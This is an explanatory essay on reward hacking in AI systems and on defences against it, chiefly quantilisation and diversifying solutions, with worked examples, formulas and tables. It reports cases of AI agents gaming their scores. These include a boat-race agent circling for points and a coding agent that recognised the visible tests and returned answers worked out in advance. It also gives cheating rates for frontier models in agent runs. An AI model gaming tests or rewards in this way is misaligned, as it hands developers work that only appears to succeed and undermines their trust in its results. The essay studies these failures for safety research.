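# Restricting acceptable outputs or diversifying solutions as defences against reward hacking

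## How an imperfect reward comes to be exploited

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system exploits a flawed score, doing very well on the measure its designers chose but failing at what they wanted from it. Researchers also call it specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reported a collection of about 60 examples from games, simulated robots and similar settings. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers still report the problem in their documentation for recent frontier language models.

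Designers can try to repair the score, but some flaw usually remains. Two defences assume this. One restricts the outputs that the system may produce or that the score accepts. The other has the system use many different high-scoring outputs, so that a single flaw does not determine the whole result.

### A boat and a compiler

The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent acts, receives points and gradually shifts towards whatever earned more of them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while, and it circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire,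 rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but its score averaged 20% above that of human players.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which generally assigns a probability to each possible output. An *output* is one complete thing the agent does: a run of the race, an answer to a question, a program. The *true reward* is what the designers actually want, here a fast finish, and the agent never observes it directly. The *proxy reward* is the score used to train the agent, here the points. The circling run is a *hack*, an output that earns a high proxy reward but fails to achieve the designers' goal.

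That definition does not require an intention to cheat or a broken learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the task specification. Better optimisation of a flawed score can make the results worse because, as they point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

The same problem arises when language models write code, with tests in place of targets. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs. The agents could see and run one set of tests, but not a second set that combined the same features the way a real user would. One job was to write a compiler for the C language, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Instead of translating, one agent's winning entry recognised the visible test programs and returned answers that the agent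 had worked out beforehand with an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the fake because it ranked entries by the visible tests.

Such blatant cases were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote parts that each passed their own test but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is a hack in the sense used here, though few people would call it cheating, and a defence has to cope with it too.

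How often current models cheat outright depends heavily on the model and the task. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of agent runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates in the same tests ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But a low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hard ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen coding problems in an environment that blocked access to the answers. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems.

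### Why the top score misleads

Even when a score's errors are purely random, choosing the top scorer favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance. The simplest procedure that shows this is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The candidates come from a *reference distribution*, which the designers trust as a starting point, such as human demonstrations or the outputs of a language model before reward training.

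In a simple model, each candidate has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its proxy reward is that value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the reward has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The highest proxy reward therefore averages 1.41 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18 among 10 candidates and 4.58 among 1,000. Value and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the highest reward. The true value of the top-scoring candidate averages 1.09 among 10 candidates and 2.29 among 1,000.

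The exaggeration more than doubles, from 1.09 for the best of 10 candidates to 2.29 for the best of 1,000. A random candidate has an even chance of an inflated score. The best of 10 has about a nine in ten chance, and the best of 1,000 is almost certain to have one.

The highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the term to best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring of N outputs. A score that is accurate on average gives little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model with a very small average error whose top-ranked option has a real payoff of zero, because the error falls on the option that the search selects.

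*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states the general principle, Goodhart's law, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong for the calculation above, where the best of 1,000 was worth twice the best of 10 despite its inflated score. The paper proves the general version: if values and errors are normal and independent, selection divides its effect between them in proportion to their variances, so the expected true value keeps rising with the score. Random error alone therefore makes the score misleading without making harder selection harmful.

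### Measuring distance and spread

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours the highest proxy scores over typical outputs. For best-of-N it grows with N. To put other procedures on a scale, researchers usually measure how far the resulting policy p has moved from the reference distribution p₀, using the *KL divergence*:

D(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) · log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

The sum runs over all outputs x, and the logarithms here are natural ones. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when p often produces things that p₀ hardly ever produces. *Entropy* involves no reference at all. It measures how evenly one distribution spreads its probability:

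H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

A policy that always produces the same output has entropy zero, and entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely.

In a simplified boat race with invented figures, human players finish the course in 90% of runs and circle for points in the other 10%, and circling scores higher. Best-of-N picks a circling run unless all N runs finish the course, so it circles with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ.

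| Policy | Share of circling | KL divergence from human play | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play (the reference) | 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Best of 10 | 65% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Best of 50 | 99.5% | 2.26 | 0.03 |

For the best of 10 samples, the divergence is 0.35 · log(0.35/0.9) + 0.65 · log(0.65/0.1) ≈ 0.89, and the entropy is −0.35 · log 0.35 − 0.65 · log 0.65 ≈ 0.65. The divergence keeps growing with N, but the entropy rises and then collapses, because the hack adds variety at first and later displaces the other outputs. So a policy that is far from its reference can be either varied or repetitive.

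When no two outputs tie on score, the divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 for the best of 10 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. The boat's divergence for the best of 10 is lower because all circling runs get the same score.

### Quality rises, then falls

Tracking true reward during optimisation is expensive because people normally have to judge the outputs. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on labels it produced and optimised language models against those. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

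For best-of-N the curve fitted a simple formula. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measuring true reward from its starting level,

true reward = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with N up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and so a gentler decline. For best-of-N there is at most one such turn, as Khalaf and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions.

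More data raises the best achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold.

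Both studies are weakened by their use of a large reward model as a stand-in judge, since such a model has flaws of its own. But the same curve appears when answers are judged by whether they are correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer each question many times and used a reward model to choose among the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model scored typical answers fairly well, but a large N produced atypical ones that it scored too highly.

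Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same divergence during training by planting a flaw in the reward. One language model graded answers, and a second added a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off. In one medical set-up, the model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The flaw did no visible damage in the other two of the eight set-ups, perhaps because the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. The model began exploiting the flaw sooner when the irrelevant feature tended to accompany good answers.

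The kind of random error in the earlier calculation cannot produce these falls. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. The theory in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) is compatible with this explanation. Errors that are independent of the true value cannot cause the fall if extreme errors are rare enough, so the errors probably depend on the true value. One of the paper's examples is a score that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors.

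The earlier calculation reproduces the curve if we keep its normal values and errors but make one candidate in 1,000 a hack, with a score of 10 and a true value of −2.

| N | Chance that a hack wins | Average true value without hacks | Average true value with hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 helps, but increasing it to 1,000 leaves the designers worse off than picking a candidate at random. The hack is also rare enough that someone who read 100 typical outputs would probably not see it.

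The hack wins because it is among the candidates and because best-of-N always selects the single top scorer. A designer could restrict the acceptable outputs by keeping the policy close to the reference distribution, making the score accept less, or drawing at random from the top-scoring share of trusted outputs, as a quantiliser does. Or the designer could spread the choice over many high-scoring outputs, in the hope that some are not hacks and that a later check will find them. These approaches can conflict, since a wider spread may include outputs that the reference distribution almost never contains. When the score is flawed and nobody knows where, is it better to restrict the agent to fewer outputs or to have it use a wider variety?

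## What counts as restricting and what counts as diversifying

A defence restricts if it limits which outputs can be selected, or how much a high score can raise an output's probability. It diversifies if it spreads probability over several high-scoring outputs when ordinary optimisation would concentrate it on one, or if it delivers several different solutions instead of one. A single method can do both, since it can limit which outputs are eligible and also control how evenly they are used. For example, *GARDO* (2025), a training method for image generators, penalises movement away from a reference model and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

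### Versions of restriction

The most direct restriction permits only outputs that a trusted source might produce. A quantiliser draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a reference distribution, so it never produces anything that the reference could not. A looser form lets the policy depart from the reference but applies a penalty, weighted by β, that grows with the distance. Both methods depend on the quality of the reference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, notes that quantilisation depends strongly on how its designers specify that distribution.

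Designers can also limit selection pressure by drawing fewer candidates or by not always choosing the one with the highest score. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the second approach on a robot controller that proposed 75 short action sequences at each step and scored them in a simulator with deliberate errors. The controller picked a sequence at random, favouring those with higher scores. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, this raised the share of episodes completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut the share with a safety violation from 7.8% to 5.2%, compared with always picking the highest-scoring sequence. When scores had very little influence on the choice, the controller lost most of the benefit of scoring.

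Another form of restriction changes the reward so that it accepts fewer outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that inspects code after it has passed the tests and gives zero reward to any it classifies as a hack. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads outputs during training and writes penalties for bad patterns that the reward model seems to score highly.

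A filter leaves the reward unchanged and discards outputs predicted to be bad. In a further test, Khattar and colleagues dropped every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. An unsafe action was still chosen in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The filter and the score relied on the same flawed simulator, so a larger pool offered more unsafe actions that looked safe and scored well. A filter can catch those actions only if it has information that the score lacks.

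### Versions of diversification

The simplest way to diversify outputs is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, which pushes a single policy to spread its probability over many outputs. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy under such a bonus gives some probability to every output, including terrible ones. The variety may also be of little use, because entropy bonuses often vary individual words without changing the overall strategy, according to Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026) in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. A defence against reward hacking needs variety in the *kind of solution*, meaning a group of outputs that work by the same strategy, however different they look. A flaw in the reward that favours one output in the group will probably favour the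 others too.

A policy can instead sample in proportion to reward. If all rewards R(x) are positive, it produces output x with probability

p(x) = R(x) / Σ R(y)

where the sum runs over all outputs y. An output with twice the score is then twice as likely. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) gives drug discovery as a use: a laboratory test on cells is a cheap, uncertain substitute for clinical trials, so it makes sense to put forward many different promising molecules. *GFlowRL* (2026) applies the same principle to reasoning by language models. With a pass/fail reward, every accepted output becomes equally likely, however rare it was in the reference distribution.

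This differs considerably from quantilising, as an example with invented figures shows. Programmers write four kinds of program for a task, and one kind returns answers copied from the tests.

| Program | Proxy reward | True reward | Human programmers | Quantiliser, q = 50% | In proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial solution | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| Sound, common method | 8 | 8 | 30% | 60% | 26% |
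| Sound, rarer method | 8 | 8 | 19% | 38% | 26% |
| Copied answers | 10 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 32% |

An agent that always chose the highest-scoring output would copy the answers every time. The quantiliser keeps this hack rare because people rarely write it. Sampling in proportion to reward makes it the most common output, because each output's probability depends only on its reward and not on how often people write it.

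The remaining version produces a set of different solutions for a later check. Hamid and colleagues train a policy on sets of solutions, scoring each set by its average reward multiplied by a measure of its diversity. In their navigation tasks, two runs count as different only if they visit different sets of rooms, which is closer to a difference in kind than a change of wording is.

Such a set helps little without the check. *RoboVerify* (2026) tested a robot system that proposes five actions and verifies them before choosing one. The system succeeded in 44.2% of trials, compared with 20.0% when it chose at random among the valid proposals and 17.5% when it proposed a single action.

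A model can also hack the diversity measure. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained to give correct and varied answers to school mathematics problems learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which made its answers differ more without changing the solutions.

### Look-alikes

Using several reward models diversifies the judges, and the policy may still settle on one output. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out what averaging can achieve. If J models have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

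σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

With ρ = 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 0.55σ², and no number of models brings it below 0.5σ². The policy can still exploit the errors that the models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell late in training while the group's score rose.

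Several rewards can still produce several solutions if the training objective is designed to do so. GX-Chen and colleagues sample a set of outputs and, for each possible reward function, count only the highest-scoring output. If m reward functions are equally likely and each has a different single best output, the optimal policy gives each of those outputs probability 1/m. This counts as diversification because the outputs reflect the uncertainty about the reward.

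Varying the training tasks is different from diversifying the solutions to each task. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 5,000 problems of each of four types generalised better to unfamiliar benchmarks than training on 20,000 problems of one type. But a model with that broader skill may still solve any given problem the same way every time.

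Exploration during training is easier to confuse with diversifying, since both use entropy bonuses. But an agent usually explores to find the best output and then commit to it, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) summarises as "Explore Early, Exploit Late". If the score is flawed, wider exploration can find the hack sooner. In SpecBench, the search had already found a genuine compiler, then came across the fake one and kept that instead.

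Much of the evidence for diversifying solutions concerns exploration. On one group of navigation tasks, the set-based method of Hamid and colleagues succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best competing method. The agent was rewarded for completing the task, so the result shows that diversity helps an agent learn but does not test whether it protects against a flawed reward.

### Cases that strain the definitions

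A quantiliser both restricts and randomises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe, even though nobody has vouched for any particular apple. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a version without a trusted source. Their agent picks uniformly among all situations whose observed reward exceeds a bar. They observe that this randomness would not help if errors in the reward fell at random. It helps because the errors tend to be in the situations a maximising agent would seek out.

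Everitt and colleagues also point out that the randomness can fail when many routes lead to one corrupt situation with a very high reward. Most high-scoring plans then pass through that situation, so a plan chosen at random probably will too. They therefore require the candidate plans to get their reward from different situations, which amounts to counting kinds of solution instead of outputs.

Drawing more candidates in best-of-N makes the pool more varied but the final choice more predictable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a model with five possible outputs, where the proxy favours two that are rare and bad. As the pool grows, average true reward rises and then falls, as in the earlier examples, ending near 0.10. The pool is most varied at the largest size, 4,096, yet the procedure almost always returns the same bad output. So best-of-N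 counts as diversification only if the whole pool goes to a later check. GX-Chen and colleagues note that training a policy to do well at best-of-N does not guarantee variety either, because a policy that always produces the top-scoring output does as well as any other.

A novel solution can be either legitimate or a hack. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its Move 37 in the second game surprised human experts and helped it win. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. A simulated robot arm also surprised people when it flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it on another. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) traces this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong point on the brick. Flipping the brick raised its bottom face, as lifting it would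 have done.

Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move and the brick flip on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and say that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Unexpectedness cannot separate the two, but they differ in how well each score matched the goal. AlphaGo was scored on winning, which its designers wanted, and the end of the game showed whether the move had worked. The flip was scored on the height of a brick's face, which was only a proxy for stacking.

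A restriction based on human behaviour would suppress both AlphaGo's Move 37 and Lee Sedol's Move 78. If a reference distribution of human play gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantiliser that kept the top 1% could multiply that by at most 100, so it would play the move at most 1% of the time. Move 78, which won admiration in the fourth game, was just as unlikely.

### Yardsticks

The *hack fraction* is the probability that an accepted output is a hack. If the bar in the programming example is 8 points, the hack fraction is 2% for the human programmers. It is also 2% for the quantiliser, which doubles the share of programs that are accepted without changing the proportion of hacks among them. Sampling in proportion to reward raises it to 38%.

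*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) warns that hacks can become more common even as the hack fraction, the share of passing outputs that are hacks, falls. Suppose a policy passes the tests 20% of the time and half of the passes are hacks, so hacks make up 10% of all outputs. If training raises the pass rate to 80% and lowers the hack fraction to 25%, hacks make up 20% of outputs. The paper also proves that the pass/fail record alone is not enough to determine the hack fraction, because the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Measuring the hack fraction therefore requires someone to audit a sample of outputs.

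Published hack rates often measure something other than the chance of a hack in a single attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) counts a series of games as hacked if the agent used a hack in any of them. If the agent had an independent 2% chance of hacking in each game, about 33% of 20-game series would count as hacked.

*Average true reward* also depends on the good outputs. In the programming example, it is 6.42 for the human programmers, 7.84 for the quantiliser and 4.94 for sampling in proportion to reward. In the pass/fail example, genuine successes rise from 10% to 60% of outputs while hacks double, so a designer who cared only about the average would welcome the change.

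An average can hide serious failures on individual tasks. Khattar and colleagues found that increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion across 60 robot tasks from 43.8% to 47.0%, despite the simulator errors. But in one task, placing a banana, increasing the number from 5 to 50 doubled the share of episodes with violations, from 40% to 80%. They highlighted that task because it showed a large effect, and each of its percentages is based on only ten episodes.

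The *worst case* is the result under the most damaging flaw that the designers cannot rule out. If they know only that one of the three top-scoring programs is a hack, the quantiliser's hack fraction could be as high as 60%, because the flaw might be in the common method. Sampling in proportion to reward would give at most 38%. The quantiliser did better against the known flaw but has the higher worst-case hack fraction. Designers still have to assume something about the flaw, because Everitt and colleagues prove that if any error in the reward is possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable true reward is at least half the worst agent's.

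*Performance given up* is how much less true reward a defence earns than always taking the top score would, when the score is right. If the fourth program were a new method that deserved its 10 points, always taking the top score would earn 10. The quantiliser would average 8.04 and sampling in proportion to reward would average 8.16, so each defence would give up nearly 2 points.

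## Quantilisation: sampling from the top share of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor designed the quantiliser for cases where nobody can find a score's flaws in advance. It needs a source of outputs that seldom do harm, but no estimate of where the flaws are. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness. People who try to cure cancer almost never do this, so a quantiliser that draws on human behaviour will rarely do it either, however well the plan scores.

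### The procedure

A quantiliser works in four steps:

1. Take a reference distribution D, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
2. Rank the outputs by proxy reward.
3. Go down the ranking and keep outputs until their combined probability under D reaches q. If the last one would overshoot, keep only enough of its probability to reach q.
4. Pick one of the kept outputs at random, in proportion to its kept probability.

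Dividing by q makes the kept probabilities add up to 1, so an output x whose full probability is kept ends up with probability D(x)/q. The quantiliser imitates D at q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, comes to always pick the highest-scoring output D can produce.

The quantiliser in the earlier programming example had q = 50% and rarely produced the copied answers that make up 1% of human programs. With q = 10%, it keeps the copied answers and fills the other nine percentage points with sound programs, so it copies 10% of the time. With q = 1%, it keeps only copied answers. Average true reward falls from 7.84 at q = 50% to 7.20 at q = 10% and zero at q = 1%.

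### Why the hidden cost has a limit

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of output x, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Let k be the average hidden cost under D. The quantiliser's probability for an output, Q(x), never exceeds D(x)/q, so

Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ [D(x)/q] · c(x) = k/q

The quantiliser's average hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of D when q is 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q is 0.01. The proof uses no information about which outputs are costly.

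In the earlier model with normal values and errors, for example, one candidate in 1,000 is a hack. If each hack does 1 unit of harm and the other candidates do none, then k = 0.001.

| q | Limit on average cost | Share of hacks | Average true value | Average true value, best of 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.52 | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | −2.00 | −0.42 |

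The cost reaches its limit in every row because the hacks have the highest scores, which is the worst case for a quantiliser. In the last row, the quantiliser does worse than best-of-N because best-of-N has a 37% chance of drawing no hack among its 1,000 candidates.

*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the quantiliser fails, possibly without warning. It suggests working backwards from an acceptable average cost r, which gives q = k/r. If k is 0.001 and the designers will accept 0.02, they should keep the top 5%. But they rarely know k. If it is really 0.01, the same quantiliser could have an average cost of 0.2, ten times what they accepted.

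### Why sample at random?

The highest-scoring output that people produce reasonably often could carry all of the hidden harm, so picking that output is risky, even though it might seem simpler than sampling.

Suppose a policy S makes some output, a, more than 1/q times as likely as D does. If a has a hidden cost of k/D(a) and every other output has none, the average cost is k under D but k · S(a)/D(a) under S, which exceeds k/q. So a policy that guarantees an average cost of at most k/q, whichever outputs carry the hidden cost, must keep the probability of every output x at or below D(x)/q. The quantiliser maximises proxy reward under that cap by giving the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probability runs out. Taylor proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

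*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies a risk in methods that pick a single action by adding its score to a measure of its resemblance to human demonstrations. When actions are continuous, the trusted distribution D gives any single action a probability of zero, so a flaw in the chosen action could do unlimited harm. A KL penalty on the whole policy is similar to quantilisation but less strict, because it penalises the average departure from D without limiting how much more likely each output can become than it is under D.

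Best-of-N also limits how much likelier any output can become. An output can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N · D(x). The best of 10 therefore makes no output more than ten times likelier, the same cap as a quantiliser with q = 0.1. It gains less proxy reward under that cap, averaging 2.18 in the normal model without hacks, against 2.48 for the quantiliser.

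The cap on best-of-N loosens as N grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant with a separate cap, M, and prove that drawing more candidates does not reduce its performance. The ideal policy under such a cap samples from the top 1/M of the reference distribution, so it is a quantiliser with q = 1/M. They measure performance by *win rate*, how often the chosen output beats a typical one on true reward, with ties counting half. They assume that the proxy and the true reward usually agree about which of two typical outputs is better.

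They prove that ordinary best-of-N is already optimal under the same assumptions if N is well chosen. Their variant makes extra samples harmless, but the designer still has to choose M.

### What the guarantee assumes

Taylor's bound applies when the proxy can overrate an output but not underrate one. Carey analysed the case where it can do both, by writing the true reward as the proxy reward plus a *hidden reward* that the agent never observes. A hidden cost is then a negative hidden reward.

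Carey first assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k under D, because people may leave a requirement out of the score but will mostly respect it in their own demonstrations. The second assumption is a limit, if there is one, on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single output can be. Carey then compares policies by the lowest average true reward they could earn under any hidden reward that fits both assumptions.

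When the hidden reward has an upper limit u, with u at least zero, the quantiliser guarantees

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q − u · (1 − q)/q

and no policy that raises some output's probability by a factor of 1/q can guarantee more. Setting u to zero gives Taylor's bound. The last term arises because the discarded outputs may have hidden benefits. Those benefits would balance serious harms in D's average, and the quantiliser could keep the harms while throwing the benefits away. This term can be large. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.01 if there are no hidden benefits, and 0.91 if they can reach just 0.1 per output.

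When hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives the best guarantee. Imitation loses at most k on average, and an agent that always takes the top score loses at most the limit. A quantiliser can also lose as much as the limit, because gains among the outputs it discards could offset the losses among those it keeps. It also earns a lower proxy reward than the pure optimiser.

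When gains and losses are both unbounded, only imitating D has any guarantee. Any other policy makes some output more likely than D does and another less likely. An enormous loss on the first output and a balancing gain on the second would leave D's average unchanged but could make the policy's average arbitrarily bad.

The programming example, with k = 0.1, shows how much the second premise matters. The figures are the average true reward each policy can guarantee.

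| Possible hidden reward | Imitation | Quantiliser, q = 50% | Always the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | 6.42 | 7.84 | 0 |
| Losses of up to 3, gains of any size | 6.42 | 5.04 | 7 |
| Losses and gains of any size | 6.42 | None | None |

The first row describes many coding tasks fairly well, since a program may be much worse than its test score indicates but is seldom much better. It fits less well when the score covers only a small part of what matters. In running a company, for example, an action could easily do far more good than its score reflects.

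### Three experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, giving each a flawed proxy and collecting recordings of people playing.

| Game | Recorded runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | Finishing in few steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
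| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The total for Hopper may contain a slip, since Carey's own 1,462 runs and a volunteer's 2,273 add up to 3,735.

The optimisers used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy reward. The imitators learned to copy the actions in all the recordings, and the quantilisers learned to copy only the share with the highest proxy reward.

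In all three games, the optimiser earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilisers earned a higher true reward than it did. In Hopper, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, though larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the optimisers in all three games but of imitation only in Hopper.

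The pattern of results does not match the theory. The quantiliser had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true reward there. But keeping a smaller share of the pinball recordings did not clearly raise even the proxy reward, so the game hardly tested the guarantee. Hopper suited the method better. Human runs with more forward lean tended to have a higher true reward, and this correlation failed only when the optimiser made the hopper lean further than people had.

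A shortage of data may explain some of the poor results. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the theorems apply to an exact quantiliser with full access to D, whereas these agents had only samples from D and learned to copy them imperfectly. The experiments support avoiding full optimisation of a bad proxy, but quantilising improved on plain imitation in only one of the three games.

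### Where a trusted distribution could come from

A quantiliser doesn't protect against harm that is already common in D. In the safety tests described earlier, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs on ordinary tasks. If designers used that model as their reference distribution and the cheating runs scored highest, a quantiliser with q = 8% would cheat every time. Human demonstrations have the same weakness if people often take shortcuts that the score doesn't penalise.

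Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a language model trained on human writing as a practical source for D. The prompt asks the model to describe how a good person would carry out the task, but the model might write as somebody who merely believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person should give better answers but is also more dangerous. Jermyn's example is a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. A very small q also selects from the model's rarest outputs, where the model might be imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist.

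Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that the prompt can weaken the guarantee. If one human text in a million contains a given prompt, conditioning on it can make a text up to a million times more likely than it is in human writing. The prompted model is then in effect a quantiliser with q equal to one in a million, before anybody ranks its answers. The designers could treat the prompted model as D instead, but they could then infer little from the safety of human writing in general and would have to examine what the model produces under that prompt.

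Jermyn concludes that quantilising adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilising also takes a lot of computation, since getting one answer from the top share q requires about 1/q samples. At q = 0.001, that means generating about 1,000 answers to use one. Jermyn suspects that developers would gain more by training a larger model for longer.

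One reply under the post objects to this comparison, arguing that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from imitation, not to make generative models safer. This assumes that D is safe and the task does not require severe filtering. The reply also suggests that developers could avoid the computation that sampling requires by training a second model on the filtered answers, and says that an unsafe D is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

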